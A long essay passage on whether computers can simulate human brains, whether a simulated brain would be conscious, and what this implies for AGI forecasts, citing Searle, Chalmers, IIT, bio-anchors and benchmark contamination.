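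Several writers have made the general point less formally. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, says that complexity theory is mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow without limit, and so has little practical bearing on what AI can do. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that arguments from complexity overlook constant factors and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI now provides most of the benefits once expected from a proof that P = NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. Codes are hard to break because they were designed to be, unlike human behaviour, which nobody designed to be hard to learn.

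These replies remove a supposed proof of impossibility, but they don't show that learning a human mind is tractable, which Guerzhoy says nobody has proved. The best evidence comes from trying to build such a mind. Language models already produce human-like responses far more often than chance, which is all that the theorem requires at the lengths they can handle.

### Learning from behaviour and copying a brain

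Even a valid version of the theorem would not apply to whole brain emulation. Ingenia sees only what people do and has to find a program that behaves the same way. Someone who emulates a brain measures the mechanism itself, so they don't have to search for such a program, just as a thief who can read the code from the back of the 20-dial lock doesn't have to try 10²⁰ combinations.

The work of copying a brain grows with the number of neurons and synapses in it, not with the number of possible brains. The cost of mapping a human brain and the missing data are serious obstacles, but neither makes the task intractable. The result in *How hard is cognitive science?* also mostly does not apply to copying, because it concerns inferring a hidden process from behaviour alone.

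The search problem can return if the measurements are incomplete. Shiu and colleagues had one main unknown in their fly model, the strength of a single synapse, and could adjust it by hand. If a model had 100 unknown values with ten plausible settings each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to try. Its builders could still succeed by testing small parts separately, since ten groups of ten values would need only 10¹¹ trials. But that requires recordings from each part, which nobody has for most of the human brain.

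## Would a simulated brain have a mind?

Suppose researchers get those recordings and build an emulation of a woman called Maria. It recalls her childhood, argues the way she does, and complains of toothache. Her friends can check whether it behaves like Maria, but finding out whether it feels pain is much harder. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. An emulation might conceivably match all of Maria's behaviour without being conscious.

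Some conclusions depend only on how the emulation behaves. If it can do Maria's job, a computer can do her job, and Chalmers's argument for AGI requires nothing more. Other conclusions also depend on the emulation having experiences, for example that Maria could outlive her body as an emulation, or that ignoring the toothache would be cruel.

### Storms, water pipes and a wall

Searle grants that a computer can simulate a brain, as it can simulate the weather. But he sees no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think or feel than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet. In his best-known argument, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. The answers convince Chinese speakers outside, yet the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the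 same rules has nothing this person lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle adapted the story to brain simulation. The person now opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The water follows the pattern of the speaker's neural activity, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle finds it absurd to say that the person and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the pipes copy the brain's pattern of activity but not its "causal powers", meaning its ability to produce a mind. He accepts that some other chemistry might also have these powers, and that a machine built from it could think.

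The pipe example persuades only people who already feel that such a system couldn't understand anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that it seems just as strange for a mass of a hundred billion neurons to be conscious, yet it happens.

Searle later argued that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one, and this argument doesn't depend on this feeling. He says that on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. A big enough wall would also be running whatever program a brain runs. In that case, running a program could not explain why brains have minds and walls don't.

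### When does an object run a program?

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replies with a definition that combines the two requirements that exclude the warming rock. An object implements a program when its parts cause one another to change as the program specifies, and would also do so in situations that never come up.

A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and accepts two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin leaves it unlocked whatever state it was in, and a push leaves it locked. Someone could record a morning's use of the turnstile and then label the successive states of a wall to match the record. But the wall still wouldn't work like a turnstile, because the labels don't make it true that the wall would have ended up "locked" if the third visitor had pushed instead of paying.

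The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program. Chalmers (1996) disputes this in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He concedes that a repaired version of Putnam's argument works for machines that take no input and whose states have no parts. He therefore describes minds with a richer kind of machine, in which each part of the overall state corresponds to a separate region of the object. A machine with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and an ordinary object such as a wall is unlikely, by chance, to be built so that it would move to the correct next state from every one of them.

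The definition still lets one object run several programs. Campero and colleagues describe a device that puts out 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1, but "or" if 5 volts stands for 0. As Searle says, we choose the labels, but our choice doesn't change how the output voltage depends on the inputs. If a mind depends on that sort of causal pattern, relabelling can't create or destroy a mind.

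Chalmers's definition raises a harder puzzle because it includes how the computer would respond to inputs it never receives. Suppose an engineer disconnects a component that Maria's emulation would not have used in the next minute. By this definition the computer no longer runs the same program, because it would now respond wrongly to some of those inputs. Yet everything that happens in that minute is the same as it would have been, and it would be odd if the engineer had changed what Maria felt. Campero and colleagues think that anyone who ties experience to unused possibilities should explain how they could matter. Chalmers's account shows that walls don't run brain programs, but it doesn't explain this.

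### What survives simulation

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Functionalists agree with Searle that a simulated storm is not a storm. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Digestion does not qualify, because a stomach whose parts were replaced with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern would not break down food. Being a computer is an organisational invariant, so a simulated computer is a computer, and a simulated calculator that displays 4 has really added 2 and 2.

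*Duplicating the Brain* observes that philosophers often contrast simulations with duplicates but rarely explain the distinction in detail. But Chalmers does offer a definite test, on which a simulation duplicates any property that is an organisational invariant and only describes the rest. The test doesn't establish whether consciousness is an organisational invariant, so neither the calculator example nor the storm example settles whether a simulated brain would be conscious. Chalmers addresses that question with a separate argument.

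### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The argument starts by supposing that Chalmers is wrong. Imagine a robot whose silicon chips have exactly the same organisation as Maria's neurons, but which feels nothing. Surgeons could then turn Maria into a copy of that robot in small steps:

1. They replace one neuron with a chip. It converts the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, calculates what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back.
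2. They replace a neighbouring neuron and join the two chips with a direct digital link.
3. They carry on until no neurons remain. Every chip does its neuron's job, so Maria's behaviour never changes.

Maria has rich experiences at the start and none at the end. Either they vanish at a single replacement or they fade over many.

Chalmers finds the sudden loss bizarre, because switching between a neuron and a chip would turn a whole field of experience on and off. But small causes sometimes have abrupt effects, as when one more book breaks a shelf. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (abstract on PhilArchive), Sebastián and Martínez (2024) warn philosophers against assuming otherwise. Chalmers argues that such changes are continuous when examined closely enough, so there must be intermediate cases. He is right about the shelf, but the intermediate range could be so narrow that replacing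 whole neurons skips it, which makes a sudden loss less absurd than he suggests.

If experience fades instead, halfway through the operations Maria watches a basketball game and sees only dull pink where she used to see bright red. She still praises the vivid uniforms, since her behaviour hasn't changed. When she feels a faint twinge, she reports a splitting headache. She reasons perfectly well but is wrong about almost everything she feels. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely. People who go blind and deny it are also badly wrong about their experience, but their reasoning is damaged, unlike Maria's.

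Searle imagined a more frightening possibility, in which the patient notices she is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in her head could be feeling this horror, because her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle would surely deny that the chips feel it.

A second version tests whether silicon might produce *different* experiences, such as blue where neurons produce red. If it did, two stages of the operation that differ in at most a tenth of the brain would have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue. Surgeons could install both versions of that tenth in one patient's head, with a switch between them. As they flipped the switch, her experience of an apple in front of her would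 alternate between red and blue without her ever noticing.

Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. He adds that performing the experiment would be pointless, because we already know the patient would report no change. For the same reason, we couldn't use her report to decide who is right. Someone who doubts that chips can support experience may also doubt that they can support judgements, in which case the half-replaced Maria isn't a rational person making enormous mistakes. This reply avoids Chalmers's conclusion, but it requires a larger doubt about what chips can do. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) turns to the social question of what people would believe. If partial replacements were common, he says, few people would believe that friends and relatives who had them, and who behaved normally, were losing their consciousness.

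### A part that answers too late

The surgeons need chips that can do a neuron's whole job. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, a forum essay, objects that Chalmers's thought experiment simply assumes such chips are possible. One reason to doubt that they are is speed. The neurons that help us locate sounds compare signals arriving less than a millisecond apart. The detailed simulation of mouse cortex ran 32 times slower than real time, and a chip that slow would take 32 milliseconds to deliver a spike due in one. By then the surrounding neurons, not having received the spike on time, would have done something different. Maria's behaviour would change at the first few replacements, and the argument depends on it staying the same.

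How serious this is depends on how much detail each chip has to calculate. The seven-layer network that imitated a cortical neuron ran far faster than the detailed model it copied, so a fast enough chip seems possible if that level of detail is sufficient. A chip that had to track individual molecules would be far too slow.

Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation, so a chip that fails to copy its neuron is not a counterexample. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle would be compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the necessary organisation. This protects the principle, but the principle is of little use if silicon brains can't exist.

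A slow simulation of the *whole* brain doesn't have this problem. Suppose the computer needs a minute to calculate each simulated millisecond. It updates every neuron before starting the next millisecond, so each spike reaches its target at the right simulated moment. One second of Maria's life takes almost 17 hours to simulate, but she could still catch a simulated ball, though not one thrown by a real person.

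The replacement argument, however, supports a slow emulation less strongly, because it concerns a brain working at normal speed. Functionalists need the further premise that overall speed makes no difference. Miłkowski (2011) argues that timing is crucial when cognitive scientists ask what a physical system is computing, and that abstract accounts like Chalmers's leave it out. Campero and colleagues report a question from their co-author, the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks whether an experience lasts for a thousand years if someone pauses the computation halfway through it and resumes it a thousand years later. They think such cases call for a richer idea of computation rather than for giving up on digital minds.

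Chalmers's reasoning about the switch suggests that slowing the computer would not change Maria's experience. If an operator halves its speed while she looks at an apple, everything in her simulated world slows down together and she has no way to notice. The argument assumes that she would notice a large change in her experience, and someone who rejects that assumption in the case of the chips can reject it here too.

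### Looking at the hardware

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a computer could reproduce everything a brain does and still not be conscious. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), which measures how far its parts form a causal whole rather than a collection of separate pieces. Φ depends on the physical connections between the parts, not on the program running on them.

Campero and colleagues give an example from the IIT literature of three circuits, each with three on-off units. All three count eight input pulses and then produce an output, and they step through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their wiring differs. According to IIT, one is a single whole with a rich structure, another is a whole with a simpler structure, and the third has a Φ of zero because it splits into two smaller systems. A network in which signals only move forward also has a Φ of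 zero, yet such a network can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs, so under IIT behaviour can't reveal whether a system is conscious.

An ordinary computer passes its work through a few processors, whatever it is simulating. Chalmers asked why IIT doesn't count the causal structure of the simulated brain, which can be highly integrated. According to Campero and colleagues, Φ stays low at every level of description because every simulated interaction goes through those processors. If that is right, Maria's emulation would feel nothing on an ordinary computer, but it might be conscious on a machine physically wired like her brain.

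Under IIT, Chalmers's surgery therefore differs in an important way from most proposals for brain emulation. The surgery keeps one physical part for each neuron, with the same connections between them, so under IIT the result might well be conscious. To get from there to a conventional computer, Chalmers needs another series of small changes. He imagines little people doing the neurons' jobs, who gradually take over one another's tasks until one person does everything and keeps track of each neuron on paper. He thinks the experience would survive, though it would not belong to that person. A defender of IIT has to say that the experience disappears along the way while behaviour stays the same, and so faces the same awkward choice between sudden loss and fading. Still, the replacement argument is better evidence that consciousness doesn't require neurons than that a program on any hardware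 is enough.

### Living things only

Biological naturalists think that consciousness requires something biological. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd distinguishes several versions of the view. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes consciousness as "a property of only, but not necessarily all, living systems". Others claim that certain biological properties, such as metabolism or electrochemical signalling, are necessary under the actual laws of nature, whether or not the system is alive. On both versions, a program that calculates Maria's metabolism doesn't metabolise anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't produce rain. Biological computationalism, by contrast, allows for a synthetic mind on the right sort of machine.

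It is hard to say why metabolism or chemistry should matter. De Weerd reports that the proposed reasons are often very tentative, and that nobody has made clear what a good explanation would look like. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers argues that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but no idea how neurons could be either, so he thinks we should assume by default that both can. That goes a little too far, because we know that some neural systems are conscious and know nothing similar about silicon. But every being known to be conscious is alive *and* has an intricately organised brain, so we can't tell from the known cases which of the two matters. De Weerd describes the debate as an apparent stalemate, and some researchers have concluded that agnosticism is the most reasonable position.

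### Which level of organisation matters?

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Seth and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, try to state this disagreement exactly in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They ask how detailed a description of a system has to be to settle whether the system is conscious, leaving aside what consciousness ultimately is. They call the coarsest description that would settle it the critical level. Two systems that match at that level can't differ in consciousness, even if they differ in finer detail.

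The last column of the table applies their five levels to an emulation of a person on an ordinary digital computer.

| Critical level | Who puts it there | Is the emulation conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Analytic behaviourists, who think that being conscious is a matter of acting in certain ways | Yes, if it behaves like the person |
| Computation | Computational functionalists | Yes, if it carries out the right processing |
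| Physical causal structure | Supporters of IIT | No, though it might be on other hardware |
| The organism | Seth and some other biological naturalists | No, because nothing in it is alive |
| The organism and its surroundings | Enactivists | Not without the right ties between a living body and its world |

Chandaria and colleagues then reconsider Searle's comparison with a storm. A simulation keeps an abstract description of a thing and leaves out its physical material. A hurricane is made of wind and water, so a simulation loses what makes it a hurricane. Addition and money depend only on the abstract pattern, which is why digital money is real money. Whether a simulated mind is a real mind depends on whether the abstract pattern is enough for a mind too. Searle's comparison works only if it isn't, so they conclude that the comparison doesn't settle the question either way.

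This rereading treats the storm argument fairly, but it doesn't answer Searle's wall argument, which denies that the computational level is an objective feature of the world. Someone who accepts Chalmers's account of implementation can set that objection aside. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also simplifies some theories, since consciousness may depend on several levels at once or on relations between them.

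They combine the levels in a statistical model and apply it to today's language models. The probability that such a model is conscious ranges from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how a person weights the levels and interprets the evidence. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measurement. An emulation would be a stronger candidate than a language model in one respect. Language models learn to imitate what people say, so a model may say it is in pain only because people say such things. Maria's emulation would complain of toothache because it reproduces the mechanism that made Maria complain. Its complaint would be better evidence of pain, at least for someone who doesn't already think that living tissue or special hardware is necessary.

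### What people would owe an emulation

According to de Weerd, most scholars agree that at least some conscious experiences, such as pain, are enough to give a being moral standing. If functionalists are right, Maria's emulation can suffer as she did, and deleting it or running it through the same painful hour a thousand times would be as serious as killing her or making her relive that hour as often. If IIT is right, the emulation's moral standing depends on the machine running it, and moving the unchanged program to hardware with different wiring could create or destroy a being that suffers. If biological naturalists are right, nothing anyone does to the emulation can hurt it, though mistreating it might still distress Maria's family.

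Misjudging whether a machine can feel could do harm either way. Chandaria and colleagues warn that granting rights to machines that feel nothing could take resources from people and animals, and could make it harder to monitor and test those machines for safety. Denying standing to machines that do feel could be worse, because operators can copy software and run it fast, which would multiply any suffering.

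Even if an emulation of Maria were conscious, it might not be her. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that "BioDave" and "DigiDave" both wake up with Dave's memories. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave should keep the house and the friends. If DigiDave is only a copy in that case, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave during the scan would make the copy Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one.

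## What does simulability imply for expectations of AGI?

A human brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms, uses about 20 watts, and can learn almost any job. Whether or not anyone ever copies one, it proves that a physical system can have general intelligence while using so little power. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible.

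This existence proof is hard to dispute, but it covers only machines made of living cells. Using it to predict *digital* AGI requires a further premise.

### From brains to digital machines

In a 2012 essay, abridged by the Oxford Martin School (2012), David Deutsch argues that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. This universality is the physical Church-Turing thesis under another name, so the argument is exactly as strong as the thesis. In the essay, Deutsch treats the thesis as a consequence of known physics, but he left the question open in his 1985 paper.

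Deutsch gave a shorter version in 2025 on a podcast, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*. People can imitate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so brains are at least as powerful as one. Deutsch adds that brains can't be more powerful, because no model of computation is more powerful than a universal Turing machine. Turing's O-machine is a more powerful model, so Deutsch must mean that nobody could build one, which is the physical thesis.

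Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter version of the argument in a speech at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025 (main passage transcribed in Shimabukuro, 2025). He predicted that AI will one day do everything people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer" and so a digital one should be able to do the same things. The premise is stronger than the argument needs, since the brain need not be a computer for a computer to simulate it. The conclusion is also too strong, because the premise supports only the claim that AI *could* do these things, rather than that it will.

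In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that a classical learning algorithm (one that runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one) can efficiently discover and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature". This claim is stronger than Deutsch's principle, which implies only that a suitable program exists. If Hassabis is right, engineers also have a practical way to find it.

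The main evidence is DeepMind's AlphaFold. A typical protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try. AlphaFold learned which shapes are plausible from some 170,000 known structures, and so avoids nearly all of the search. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis suggests why this should work elsewhere. Living things have survived evolution, mountains have survived erosion, and planets have settled into lasting orbits, so they all have regularities that a neural network could learn. Hassabis acknowledges that factoring large numbers may lack such regularities and that chaotic systems may be hard to model. He proposed the idea in his Nobel lecture, and says such lectures are meant to be a little provocative.

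AlphaFold's success doesn't show that the conjecture extends to AGI. The Nobel lecture lists what makes a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding met all these conditions after biologists had spent decades measuring structures. Nobody has comparable data on how a human brain's wiring produces its activity, or a single measure of success for general intelligence. The lecture also suggests that the conjecture might bear on whether P = NP, but that question is about worst cases rather than the cases found in nature.

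### Possible is not the same as soon

The Sun is an existence proof that nuclear fusion releases energy. Physicists worked out the main reactions in the 1930s, yet nobody sells electricity from a fusion reactor. Engineers could not infer from the Sun when a reactor would work, and they could not copy how it holds its fuel together, because that requires the mass of a star.

The brain argument also implies nothing about timing, and its supporters have combined it with very different views. In 2012 Deutsch combined it with the view that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* reports that Sutskever, starting from nearly the same premise, spoke of three, five or perhaps ten years. The argument does not favour a method either. According to The Decoder, Sutskever had indicated in late 2024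 that the existing approach to scaling up AI had reached its limits and that the field needed new ideas.

Deutsch thinks we lack the theory needed to build AGI. On the podcast, he says that AGI is the one kind of program we don't understand "even in principle", and that the first sign of progress would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is. He finds language models very useful but thinks they lead in almost the opposite direction. However, evolution produced human brains by mutation and selection, without any theory of intelligence, which is evidence that a theory isn't necessary. Engineers who train networks by trial and error might also succeed without one, though this isn't guaranteed.

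The 2012 essay also argues that the missing idea must be fairly compact. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so whatever makes the difference must fit into the small part of our DNA that chimpanzees don't share. But a small change can transform a long program only if that program already exists, and engineers don't have the equivalent of an ape's brain to start from.

Proof that computers can simulate brains should change most AGI forecasts only slightly. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 95% chance that digital AGI is possible, and a 60% chance that it will arrive by 2040 if it is possible. Their overall probability for 2040 is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, and the proof would raise it only to 60%. If they were instead 95% sure that digital AGI was impossible, with the same 60% estimate if it is possible, the proof would take them from 3% to 60%. The argument therefore matters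 mainly to people who doubt that AGI is possible in principle.

### Turning brain estimates into dates

Several researchers have tried to estimate when advanced AI will arrive by adding more premises. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

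Cotra started from a brain estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. From the proportions of existing networks, she worked out that a model performing 10¹⁶ operations per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation needed for training is then

*F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

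Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α are constants that describe how data requirements grow with model size. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback on its performance. The horizon is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but could be years for one that learns to run a company from the company's success or failure.

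The result ranges from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Even the lower figure implies 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or about 30 million years, whereas a 32-year-old has lived about 10⁹ seconds. The brain estimate is the same at both ends of the range, so the ten-million-fold difference comes entirely from uncertainty about learning, which does not depend on the brain's speed.

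Cotra also gave some weight to other starting points, such as the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, the size of the human genome, and all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution. She then projected how fast chips and algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

That date hasn't arrived, so the forecast can't be judged yet, but some of its inputs have already proved wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with five years of data. Both had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing quite well. But they expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about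 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, "effective compute" (computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Correcting the numbers moves the median date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier of AI than on older tasks that researchers have largely mastered.

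The brain estimates mattered surprisingly little. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one discards every starting point except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. The revised date of 2030 could also be wrong, since it assumes that present trends will continue and that computation and ordinary improvements in algorithms will be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had objected that if the existing approach wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. So far, the existing approach has instead improved faster than Cotra expected.

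### If emulation turns out to be impossible

If engineers can emulate a human brain, they can build AGI, since the emulation would have the abilities of the person it copied. But AGI could still be possible even if brains can't be emulated. Similarly, birds showed that things heavier than air can fly, but the Wright brothers' aeroplane used fixed wings and propellers. A proof in 1850 that no flapping machine could carry a person would have discouraged many inventors without ruling out the aeroplane.

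How much a failure of emulation would count against AGI depends on the reason for it:

| Why emulation fails | What follows for AGI by other routes |
|---|---|
| Some brain process is uncomputable | Digital AGI is in doubt if human abilities depend on that process, but a different kind of machine might use the process too |
| Simulating the brain is intractable | Ordinary computers might be too slow for whatever the brain does this way, but the same abilities might not require it |
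| The simulation is infeasible | Little, because another program could have the same abilities with far less computation |
| The model is unavailable | Almost nothing, because the builders of other systems don't need measurements of a brain |

The evidence for uncomputable or intractable processes in the brain is weak. The serious obstacles to emulation are missing data about the brain and, for very detailed models, the amount of computation required. Neither blocks other routes to AGI. The developers of today's language models took some inspiration from neurons but did not need to measure synapses.

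### Which would come first?

The neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 gave a median date of about 2125 for the first human emulation. Even people whose AGI forecasts are much later than Sutskever's usually name a date well before that. AI companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while brain emulation is a small research field that has not yet produced a convincing emulation of a worm.

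Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but much of the remaining work is physical. Even if better software made tracing the neurons nearly free, someone would still have to preserve, stain and photograph the brain. LICONN, a recent method that swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take a million microscopes most of a year. Faster optics would help a great deal, but researchers would also need to learn the rules by which synapses change, which means growing neurons for months at a time and measuring them. It would also be reckless not to try the whole procedure on mice first. Even with help from superhuman AI, the first human emulation would probably take at least a year.

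It would also be expensive to run. A neuron-level model's 1 to 3 petabytes would fill the memory of about 12,500 to 37,500 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of Maria's thought would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. But by Carlsmith's estimate, a single H100 is probably about fast enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks, given the right program.

Some AI safety researchers have hoped that emulations of trusted people could supervise AI systems that are less like humans, or be a safer starting point for superhuman intelligence. Because of its timing and cost, emulation is unlikely to help unless governments halt other AI development long enough for it to catch up. An emulation of a trustworthy person might also be unreliable if there were a slight error in how its simulated synapses learn, since small doses of a drug can change a person's judgement.

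### What contaminated benchmarks prove

If AGI arrives by a route other than brain simulation, the best evidence that it is approaching will come from the AI systems themselves. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the usual evidence, rising scores on standard tests, is much weaker than it looks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in public software. Leading models scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the scores after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Those solutions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, so a high score may reflect recall rather than skill.

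The same audit examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith rightly count this against the benchmark too, but such flaws make models look worse than they are, whereas contamination makes them look better. The audit therefore shows that the score is unreliable, but not that the models' real ability is lower than the score suggests.

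Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new tasks are longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. Other kinds of test also have problems. When researchers hid *wrong* options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score.

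These are good reasons to distrust scores in a product announcement, but they aren't reasons to think AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith agree that a faulty test proves nothing either way about what it was meant to measure.

Van Rooij and Guest also charge that current systems are "decoys", human-like only in casual tests. Their theorem doesn't establish this, but it could still be true of particular systems. It fits an example Hassabis gave early in 2026, in which models that could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems sometimes failed at elementary mathematics when someone rephrased the question. A human mathematician wouldn't do that. An uneven pattern of abilities is good evidence that a system doesn't think as people do, and a reason not to infer general competence from a few impressive answers. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a machine could match the range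 of human abilities while working differently from a human.

### Results that contamination cannot explain

In July 2026 AI produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can reverse the effect of other polynomial formulas. According to Goldberg, the conjecture had stood since 1884, and the counterexample is a few lines long and easy for anyone to check. The proofs about fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis later in the year were also new. AI could not have recalled these results from memory, because nobody had found them before. A decoy might fool a person in conversation by sounding human, but that would not make a false proof correct.

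Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, did not predict this and didn't believe it until she saw it at the end of July. She points out that the models have taken in the whole of past mathematics, which no person could do. That is an advantage over people, not contamination. Goldberg now thinks next month's model could probably do in minutes what a doctoral student does in four years.

Software provides similar evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to half, and calls this the model's "time horizon". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models had reached 27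 hours, more than three working days, on a set of harder tasks that were also new, so memorised solutions to old problems can't explain their success.

These results leave out much of what people can do. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the tasks of that length, and many employers would dismiss a person who did. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers someone can check, which excludes much of the work of a manager, a teacher or a diplomat, although METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. A task lasting a few days can't show whether a system would keep learning from its mistakes over a year in the same job. People also have to notice which problems are worth solving, and the famous mathematical cases of 2026 didn't test this because the problems had been on mathematicians' lists for decades.

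Hassabis and Goldberg both regard this last ability as the important one. Early in 2026, Hassabis said that AI systems lacked "true creativity", meaning the ability to propose something like the Riemann hypothesis and not just prove it. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He called it an open question whether larger models would be enough for AGI or a few more breakthroughs would be needed. Goldberg doubts that AI will ever introduce the key ideas mathematics needs next. She gives no reason why it couldn't, and AI had surprised her only two months earlier, but solving problems that people set does not show that AI can set good ones itself.

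Deutsch accepts a test of the same kind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 between Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity (reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity) and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said that this would convince him. He would be judging the machine by what it did and how it explained itself, not by whether it resembled a brain.
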